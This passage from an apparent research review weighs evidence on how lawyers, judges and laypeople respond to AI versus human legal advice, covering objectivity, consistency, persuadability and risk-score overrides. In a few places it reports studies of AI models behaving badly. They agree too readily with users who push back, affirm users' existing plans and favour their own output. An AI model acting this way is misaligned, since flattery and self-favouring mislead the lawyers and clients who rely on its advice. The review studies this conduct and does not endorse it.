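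Average donations were £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One likely reason is that ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively when they named one. ChatGPT also affirmed what the person was already planning in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, which could make it popular without changing people's minds.

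In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65, so the high ratings could reflect effort and detail as much as any view of machines. The human advisers were also ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charities, so the comparison differs from a client's choice between an AI system and a solicitor.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in who took part, what they had to do and what the researchers measured. Only Harasta's included practising lawyers.

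| Experiment | Participants | Task | Was the advice the same under both labels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | Predicting test results | Almost identical | Chose the machine more often and followed it slightly more closely |
| Bogert and colleagues | Online workers | Word puzzles | Yes | Changed more answers after machine advice |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Laypeople | Rating legal advice | No, but one group knew the source and one did not | Preferred AI advice only when the source was hidden |
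| Harasta and colleagues | Lawyers and law students | Rating legal documents | Yes | Gave higher marks to the human label |
| Aydin and Malle | Laypeople | Parole and insanity cases | Yes | Moved equally by both, but approved less of the AI |
| Watamura and colleagues | Laypeople | Sentencing | Yes, with the recommendations swapped | No difference |
| Maier and colleagues | Laypeople | Donating to charity | No | Rated AI advice higher but donated no differently |

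Researchers usually call such results algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion. These terms describe whether people favour the machine, but they don't explain why, which is the useful question. Saying that the partner followed the AI memo because of algorithm appreciation only restates that she favoured the machine.

The nature of the task is one possible explanation. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for the decision to take account of individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a person. Predicting a test score from a profile meets both conditions reasonably well. Sentencing a woman who killed a violent husband seems to fail the second, yet the Japanese participants still showed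 no preference for the judge. Watamura and colleagues suggest that people also value objectivity in a criminal trial and expect it from AI, rightly or wrongly, and that this may have offset their reluctance to use AI.

Legal work includes both kinds of task. A lawyer might prefer a machine's answer on whether the restaurant chain's order for ovens formed a contract, since that depends mostly on a rule. The same lawyer might want a colleague's view on whether the bookseller should give up her lease, because the answer depends on her plans, her savings and how much risk she can bear. Kennedy and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their respondents favoured the algorithm over a judge for forecasting reoffending but relied most on people for sentencing.

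The results also depend on who the human adviser is. In the two experiments where people followed the machine more, the human advice came from an anonymous stranger or a crowd. When it came from a lawyer, a legal advisor or a veteran judge, the preference for machines disappeared or reversed. This fits a proposal by Hou and Jung, cited by Aydin and Malle, that people accept an algorithm's advice when a study describes it as powerful and competent, and reject it when a study describes it as less competent than people. On this view, people mainly use the label to judge how expert the adviser is likely to be, and the results need not reflect a general preference for or against machines.

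Seeing a machine make mistakes can also turn people against it. Harasta and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same error. Neither Sele and Chugunova nor Aydin and Malle told participants during the task whether the advice had been right. Lawyers have read a great deal about citations invented by AI, and Harasta and colleagues think this may have led their participants to look for flaws.

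Differences in what researchers measure only partly explain the mixed findings. The analysis that MIT Sloan describes found appreciation of AI more likely in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. That matches the donation experiment, where people praised ChatGPT but acted no differently. But in the parole and insanity cases, people viewed the AI adviser less favourably, even though its arguments influenced them just as much. In these experiments, people's opinions of an adviser were a poor guide to its influence.

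Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in research on consumers. On average, they found a slight aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, but responses varied with the kind of product and the name researchers gave the technology. An average difference of that size means that a person considering a human option would respond more favourably than a person considering an AI option about 56% of the time. They argue that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

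### What can be said about lawyers

Lawyers seem to judge AI advice differently depending on whether they know its source. The law professors preferred AI answers when they could not tell who had written them, while the Czech lawyers gave a document lower marks, at least for its language, when it carried an AI label. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that AI influences lawyers mainly through what it writes, and that an AI label, if anything, lowers their opinion of the text. This conclusion is tentative because the professors read short answers to students' questions, the Czech lawyers read a routine acknowledgement of debt, and neither group had to decide a case.

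The Czech result may also be out of date. Its data date from early 2024, and far more lawyers use AI now, according to LexisNexis's surveys. Lawyers who use AI every day may no longer treat an "AI" label on advice as a warning, or they may have learned from AI's mistakes to take that warning more seriously.

A wrong memo can mislead lawyers whether it is attributed to an AI or a person, so a law firm can know that wrong AI memos are dangerous without knowing whether lawyers discount machine advice. If they do, labeling a memo as AI-written provides some protection, which a firm would remove by circulating the memo under an associate's name.

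## Is machine advice in fact more objective?

A lawyer who gives an AI memo more weight than a colleague's may justify this by saying machines are more objective. If that is true, the extra weight could be good judgment rather than bias. But "objective" can mean at least four things: the adviser has no stake in the outcome, it gives the same answer to the same case, legally irrelevant facts don't affect its answers, or its answers are correct.

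An adviser can be objective in every other way and still be wrong. Suppose the AI system in the oven case always applies the general rule on offer and acceptance. It has no stake in who wins, gives the same answer every day, and treats a struggling family business the same as a chain that mistreats its staff. But it overlooks the sales statute, so it tells every buyer to drop a good claim. A less consistent colleague who likes the client could give better advice if they knew that statute.

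### No stake in the outcome

An AI system does not bill by the hour or seek promotion, so it lacks some of the motives that can distort a colleague's advice, but its advice can still be biased towards one side.

Training AI models to be helpful can make them agree too readily with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, found signs of it when they used AI models as judges. Each model first decided an appeal from the facts alone and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large thinking budget, changed its decision in 11% of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when it came as the user's reply to the model's earlier answer. The larger models from Google and OpenAI showed little or no sign of this. So a lawyer who argues against an unfavourable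 memo may persuade some models too easily.

AI models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less inclined to prefer their own output. That matters if a law firm asks an AI system to choose between a memo the system wrote and one an associate wrote.

### The same answer to the same case

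Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found an element of chance in AI answers to legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, they recall James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed for deciding a child custody question by tossing a coin. They turned 500 split decisions of US federal appeals courts into short questions with the facts and each side's best arguments, then asked each of three models every question 20 times, using the settings that should make the answers most consistent. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

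A question counted as unstable even if only one of the 20 answers differed, so a second answer would contradict the first less often than these figures suggest. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument. But a lawyer who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that the model could have given a conflicting one.

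Those models date from 2024, and newer ones appear more consistent. When Suttle and Lillis gave models 15 hard cases without any arguments, large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave their most common answer 89% to 97% of the time. The least consistent small model did so 71% of the time.

Even a recent model can reach a different conclusion about a rule when it has to consider other rules at the same time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether chatbot replies broke certain rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply about giving melatonin to a child broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long document that included the same rule. All the models tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew. These were rules for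 chatbots, not statutes, but legal problems also tend to involve many rules at once.

Human judges also vary. *Man and machine* cites studies in which asylum outcomes varied extremely between judges, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. A law firm whose lawyers all use one consistent AI model could therefore give more uniform advice than one whose lawyers each ask a different colleague.

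### Indifference to irrelevant facts

The best-known evidence that AI ignores irrelevant facts comes from repeating, with AI, the earlier experiment in which legally irrelevant sympathy influenced judges more than law students. Spamann and Klöhn had run it on 31 US federal judges and later on students. The case was a military commander's appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether an earlier decision favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

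In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o four versions of the same case, 25 times each. The figures below are the approximate rates at which each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences between the groups.

| Precedent | Defendant | GPT-4o | Federal judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
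| Favours reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Favours reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o's decisions, unlike the judges', depended on the precedent and hardly at all on the defendant. But even when the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs, and Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards upholding lower courts' decisions. Upholding the conviction was not strictly an error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding.

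Whether sympathy affected GPT-4o also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge, the defendant's character made a significant difference, though GPT-4o's written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. Lawyers usually ask AI for an assessment rather than a ruling, so this version is closer to how they use it.

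Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models, four of which could read the full case materials. They ran each of these four at two settings, and sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs. In one of those four, the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Sympathy had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models they tried, at either setting. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had missed the sympathy cues because it read summaries of the longest documents, but the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

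The order of the evidence should not affect the judgment either. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each made 720 judgments on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In some runs, the model also gave a rating after the first passage. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in Poland that combined judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople.

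| Who judged | Interim rating | Average guilt rating, incriminating evidence first | Average guilt rating, incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

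The order influenced GPT-4o about as much as it influenced people, and GPT-5.2 considerably less. The order effect grew in every group when there was an interim rating. A lawyer who uploads a file in stages and asks for a view after each one could increase the effect in the same way. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points, while telling it to act as a legal expert made no reliable difference, and no instruction removed the effect.

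Models that can process images may also be influenced by how attractive a person looks. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which such models attributed better qualities to beautified faces in more than 80% of the relevant social scenarios.

### Persuasion by the stronger advocate

The skill of a party's lawyer is harder to classify. A judge should respond to good arguments, but the outcome of a case should not depend on which side could afford the better lawyer.

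To measure this, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty set-ups of other or the same models then decided the cases, each time reading one argument per side from two different advocates. Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so two advocates should each win about half their contests if only the merits counted. The researchers measured the departure from half as

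p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were less persuadable than many others, but when they judged, the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in roughly 66% to 79% of contests.

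Some of this may be a proper response to the law. Advocates did slightly better when they had seen the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content had some effect. But the models also seem to have responded to features that lawyers would not value. The AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of the arguments ranked GPT-4o's lowest. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard of comparison.

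Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large models from the three companies. These changes can't be excused in the same way. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that "we cannot treat AI models in the legal domain as objective analysts". This is a fair warning against assuming objectivity, but the experiment had no human judges, so it can't show that AI is less objective than they are. *Man and machine* lists evidence that framing, hindsight and other irrelevant influences also affect human judges.

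Low persuadability is not always a good sign. Some small models seldom changed their answers when given both sides of an argument, but changed them easily when given only one. Suttle and Lillis infer that these models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and decided partly at random.

### Correctness

AI models have done best on a question with a fairly clear legal answer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the experiment, a woman suffers $750,000 of non-economic harm, such as pain and disfigurement, in a car accident. The judge must decide whether to apply Kansas law, which then limited such damages to $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no limit.

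In some versions, the court sits in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, it sits in South Dakota, whose standard is looser: the judge decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and uses that state's law. The experimenters took that state to be the one where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

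In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the answer that the experimenters treated as correct. The judges did so in 52% of cases, which is close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. Sympathy had no significant effect on any of the models or on the judges. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real case.

GPT-4.1 scored 50%, and its errors resemble the oven example. It always applied the law of the state where both parties lived, whichever court was deciding, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. A Wyoming lawyer who tested it by repeating the question, or by making the plaintiff more or less likeable, would not have noticed the error.

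Correctness is much harder to establish on disputed questions. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with the appeals courts only 46% to 54% of the time, but this is not strong evidence against the models because the judges had disagreed among themselves. The models agreed with each other more often, 70% to 79% of the time, perhaps because their training was similar or because the summaries favoured one side. Either way, a lawyer who confirms one AI system's answer with another has less independent support than it appears.

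### From objectivity to extra weight

The argument for giving machine advice more weight has three premises:

1. A machine's advice is more objective than a colleague's.
2. More objective advice is more likely to be right.
3. Advice that is more likely to be right deserves more weight.

Some models are more objective than people in some respects. GPT-5.2 was less sensitive than people to the order of evidence, and GPT-5 was far more accurate than judges on choice of law. But GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as people were, and how a lawyer frames a question can make a model more partial. Greater objectivity therefore has to be shown for each model and kind of question.

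The main weakness in this argument is the inference that objective advice is right. If "objective" means correct, the inference is trivial, but a machine's lack of a career or favourites doesn't show that it is objective in that sense. If "objective" means disinterested, consistent or indifferent to irrelevant facts, the inference needs further support, because removing one source of error improves advice only if other errors don't grow to replace it.

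For an estimate such as the value of a claim, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Bias is how far the average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how widely the estimates scatter. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, an AI system values it at $130,000 every time, and a colleague's valuations average $100,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $30,000 for the AI system and $20,000 for the colleague, so the colleague is more accurate even though the AI system is perfectly consistent. If both had the same bias, the AI system's consistency would make it the better adviser.

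The third premise is sound as long as giving advice more weight doesn't mean accepting it unchecked. A lawyer who knows something the AI system doesn't, such as an unwritten promise between the parties, may reasonably prefer her own view even if the system is usually more accurate.

The argument therefore works where someone has tested a model on similar questions and found it more accurate than the available colleague. A lawyer with a routine choice-of-law question has some reason to prefer GPT-5's answer to a hurried human one. But that reason comes from GPT-5's record of right answers, and the lawyer would have equally good reason to prefer a person with the same record.

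### When strict rule-following is a fault

An accuracy score depends on which answers are counted as correct, and law sometimes calls for discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct outcome. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the plaintiff's treatment were all in Kansas, even though both parties lived in Nebraska. If that was a legitimate use of judgment, the judges did better than their score of 52% suggests, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects its agreement with the experimenters' reading.

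The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law, as the experimenters read it, required it in 46%. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's standard and 8 under Wyoming's rule, which fits the idea that judges use the discretion a standard gives them to avoid results they find unjust. But Wyoming's rule left no such discretion, and when it required the limit and the plaintiff was the sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied it, though few judges saw that version.

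*Judge AI* treats strict rule-following as a possible sign of inferior judgment, since GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as the law students did and few people would want students to replace judges. This assumes that the judges departed from precedent because of experience rather than bias, which their results don't obviously support. They upheld the conviction in about 65% of cases when the precedent supported doing so and about 86% when it favoured reversal. That difference is hard to explain as wise discretion, though with only 31 judges it may be chance.

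Strictness is easier to defend where a legal decision depends on a single measurable factor. New York law required judges to decide bail only on the risk that a defendant would not return to court. *Judge AI* cites a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the offence. Even then, a defender of discretion could argue that the judges were compensating for a statute that ignored public safety.

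It may be difficult to make an AI model exercise discretion by asking it to. When the researchers told GPT-4o to decide the appeal as a legal realist, who gives weight to policy and moral consequences, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction, but added policy reasons. Yet when asked how five fictional judges with different philosophies would rule, it predicted that two would reverse the conviction.

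This also matters to practising lawyers because their clients need to know what a court is likely to do. If her lawyer relies on a memo that strictly applies the Kansas limit, the injured woman may settle for $250,000 when many judges would have found a way to award three times as much. GPT-4o predicted judges' decisions poorly in the war crimes case. When asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 (about 70%) for every version of the case, while the share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40% to 100%.

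## When judges and lawyers reject machine advice

American judges have worked with risk scores, a form of machine advice, for more than twenty years. A score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, and it often comes with a recommendation, such as release or bail. Judges often don't follow these recommendations closely, which suggests that people with legal training don't generally defer to machines.

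*Man and machine*, a review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, describes three field studies that all report high rates of override, or decisions that depart from the recommendation. It finds no sign that judges over-rely on scores. The effect on outcomes is less clear. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration where courts used risk tools. That would lower an incarceration rate of 30% to about 21%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

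Most of this research is American, and most of the scores come from simple statistical models with a few inputs. The review also leaves out systems that draft legal documents. The review is good evidence against the idea that judges defer to any machine, but it doesn't cover case solutions.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the score but also departed from it in systematic ways, and that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. They also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of what we would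 expect if familiarity made judges more deferential.

Some of the judges' departures from the tool's advice seem lenient. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. Other departures may reflect racial bias. *Man and machine* reports that Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied.

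*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing score, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". The study attributes this more to organisational causes than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had their own norms about the reports that judges receive before sentencing, and the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of resistance. These compromises removed much of the tool's content, so judges may have been right to ignore it.

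### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, according to Hoodline's *Harvard Study Questions AI's Efficacy in Judicial Bail Decisions in Dane County* (2024). The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation for either cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money to leave jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

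*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. Whether the judge saw the score was random, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. The percentages below come from the researchers' published counts.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |
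| Signature bond when the score recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

In *Man and machine*, judges agreed with the recommendation in about 75% of cases when they had seen it and 70% when they had not. The paper reports 70% as the rate at which judges followed a recommendation they had seen, but that figure matches the cases without it, so it measures coincidence. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, too large an effect to put down to chance, and removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements.

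The judge's overall use of cash bail barely changed, because the score moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it. Most of the remaining disagreement was over recommendations for cash bail. The judge refused almost half of these, but only about one in nine recommendations for a signature bond.

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, the researchers had to account for some mistakes by the judge that don't appear in the data. A court can observe whether someone on a signature bond commits a new crime, but not whether someone who received cash bail would have committed one on a signature bond.

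Random assignment solves part of this problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same whether or not the judge sees the score. Call the share of cases in which such a person receives a signature bond R, and the share in which such a person receives unnecessary cash bail U. Then

U(with score) + R(with score) = U(without) + R(without)

so any rise in R means an equal fall in U. If the score raised R from 60% to 61% of cases, it must have lowered U by one point. The researchers can observe R, so they can calculate the change in U without knowing its level.

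Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The results were similar when they looked separately at cases where the recommendation was cash bail and cases where it was a signature bond. So there is no evidence that the judge accepted the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones.

The judge was nevertheless right not to follow the score every time, because always following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Whether the judge's own decisions were better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. They were clearly better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive.

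These are interim results from one judge, covering around 40% of the trial's cases. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky. The trial's design may also have affected the results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that how much judges respond to a score depends on how researchers set up the experiment. For example, a judge who sees a score in half of all cases may treat it differently from one who sees it in every case.

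### Software that lawyers left unused

In another field experiment, public defenders, who represent clients unable to afford a lawyer, received software that predicted those clients' sentences. A good prediction helps a client decide whether to accept a plea bargain. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) reprints an email, apparently from an early stage of the project, that describes a tool for estimating the range of likely outcomes from a client's characteristics.

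Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* that the defenders had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand but used it too little for anyone to measure its effect on sentences. In the researchers' tests, the software predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did, so they were passing up useful help.

Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to several reasons. The defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would be worth the effort. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. This objection is sometimes sound, since a defender may know that the prosecutor's main witness has left the state. But extra information improves a prediction only if the person gives it the right weight, and here the algorithm was more accurate even without it.

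The algorithm's design also raised ethical questions that reduced trust. Greater accuracy would not answer some objections of this kind. One public defender refused to join a study of plea-bargaining software. In a statement published by the National Association for Public Defense, the defender argued that an office without time to investigate its cases has too many cases, and that the software "sends the wrong message".

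Experiments on reliance measure how people respond to advice they have seen, so they don't capture lawyers who never open the software. As with under-reliance, the client loses the benefit of a better prediction, but the remedy is different. Showing lawyers that a system is accurate may help those who read its advice and dismiss it, but do little for those who find it inconvenient to log in.

In a Dutch case study, using an AI system affected legal experts' decisions, which suggests that professionals do not always resist machine advice. For *Justitia ex machina*, Kolkman, Bex and colleagues (2024) helped develop the system for traffic violation appeals at a court while studying how people there used it. They combined interviews, observation and documents with a user experiment, and compared decisions made by the system, by legal experts with its help, and by legal experts alone.

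That finding shows that legal experts don't simply ignore AI, but it doesn't show whether they adopted wrong answers. Kolkman and colleagues concluded that AI works best as support for legal decisions, and that the way the court handles traffic appeals may reduce some of the risks. They also described tensions between the system and officials who are used to exercising discretion in individual cases.

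### What an override proves

A high override rate shows that people don't obey a machine blindly, but not that they judge its advice well, because someone who rejected recommendations by tossing a coin would also override many of them. A better test is whether people reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each case has only two possible outcomes. In the invented figures below, judges A, B and C each override 30 recommendations.

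| Judge | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| A | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 |
| B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 26 |
| C | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 14 |

Judge A can't tell good advice from bad. Judge B can, but still makes more mistakes than someone who always follows the system, because right advice is so much more common that rejecting even a small share of it adds more mistakes than rejecting wrong advice prevents. If rejecting right advice is as bad as following wrong advice, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are of wrong advice, as with judge C, and this gets harder to achieve as the system gets better.

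*Man and machine* describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, a minority of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups had information beyond the algorithm's score, but only the better judges seem to have used the relevant information.

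The clearest case of people rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice involved child welfare workers rather than lawyers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It flagged the most serious as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one of those without an investigation. A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

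De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They overrode the mistaken flags more often even though overriding took extra effort and they didn't know about the fault.

They were better still at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results supported these decisions, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range. Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern outside the highest range.

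This is encouraging, but the workers still went along with more than half of the wrong flags. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the tool should have calculated, and many of the errors were small. The study analyzed ordinary records after the fact, so it can't establish why the workers did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still open the original records, which were correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unknown whether people who start with the tool would notice as much.

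The same article cites a study of judges in Maryland, where human errors sometimes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. This could reflect a preference for leniency as much as skill at spotting mistakes. The Dane County judge leaned the same way. A trial that planted errors in only one direction would make such judges look better at spotting mistakes than they are if the errors were harsh, and worse if they were lenient.

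### Why a case solution may be harder to reject

A risk score contains no argument, so a judge who already has reasons for release can keep them. The memo in the oven case gives reasons, so a lawyer who wants to reject it has to find the flaw. People readily adopt reasons along with a conclusion, as the data analysts did when they repeated their AI agent's arguments as their own. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar concern about the child-welfare tool. If it had displayed the information behind each score, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the records.

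Rejecting an AI memo also takes more work than rejecting a bail score. A judge must decide on bail with or without a score, and overriding it usually takes no extra time. A lawyer who throws out a memo has to research and write another. This would explain why many lawyers use AI for research while Pennsylvania's judges ignored a score that saved them no work. The public defenders also fit this explanation, since their software added a step to their day.

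Deciding similar cases repeatedly probably helps judges reject machine advice. The Dane County judge decided hundreds of such cases without the score during the trial alone, and so could compare the score with an established way of deciding. Call workers had the same advantage. The restaurant chain's lawyer may see one dispute about added terms in ten years, and so has little experience to compare the advice with.

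The type of question also differs. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about what people will do. Such predictions will sometimes be wrong, which reduces trust in the system. A legal question with a settled answer is closer to diagnosis. Judges may also reject a prediction they believe, because sentencing has purposes other than preventing crime, whereas a lawyer who believes an AI memo's account of the law has little reason not to use it.

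Professional pride alone is a less convincing explanation. It might lead judges to resist recommendations about bail or prison, which intrude on decisions the law gives to them, and to welcome research memos, which do not. But the public defenders didn't use their software even though it took no decision away from them. Czech lawyers also gave lower marks to drafting labelled as AI-generated, which suggests that lawyers can also be critical of AI when it writes documents.

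Nobody appears to have tested these explanations separately. Risk scores and case solutions differ in all of these ways, and different professionals use them. Researchers could give judges the same bail recommendation either as a bare score or as a draft order with reasons, and make some recommendations wrongly harsh and others wrongly lenient. If judges followed the wrong draft orders more often than the wrong scores, their record of overriding scores would be little reassurance that judges and lawyers would reject wrong advice in legal memos.

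## Do lawyers do better with AI advice than without it?

People can follow some wrong advice and still do better overall than they would without it. The law students who used the Default Assistant did slightly worse than unaided students where it was wrong, but they made about half as many errors in total. Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right, how much it helps when it is right, and how much harm it does when it is wrong.

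### The break-even point

Suppose that right advice raises accuracy by b percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by h points, and a share p of the advice is right. The average change in accuracy is

pb − (1 − p)h

which is positive when

p > h / (b + h)

In the invented figures for the oven case, 75% of lawyers chose the right answer working alone and 45% did so after a wrong AI memo, so the loss from a wrong memo (h) is 30 points. If a right memo would raise accuracy to 95%, the gain (b) is 20 points. The break-even point is then 30/50, or 60%. A system that is right 80% of the time would raise average accuracy by 10 points, to 85%, while one that is right half the time would lower it by 5 points, to 70%.

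Over-reliance on AI does harm even when 80% of the advice is right. In every 100 cases, right advice prevents 16 errors and wrong advice causes six. The clients harmed are usually not the ones who benefit.

Goddard's experiment with general practitioners gives rough real-world values for b and h. If every harmful switch followed wrong advice and every improvement followed right advice, b was about 19 points and h about 17, so the break-even point was advice that is right about 48% of the time. The advice was right 70% of the time, so the doctors gained overall despite some over-reliance.

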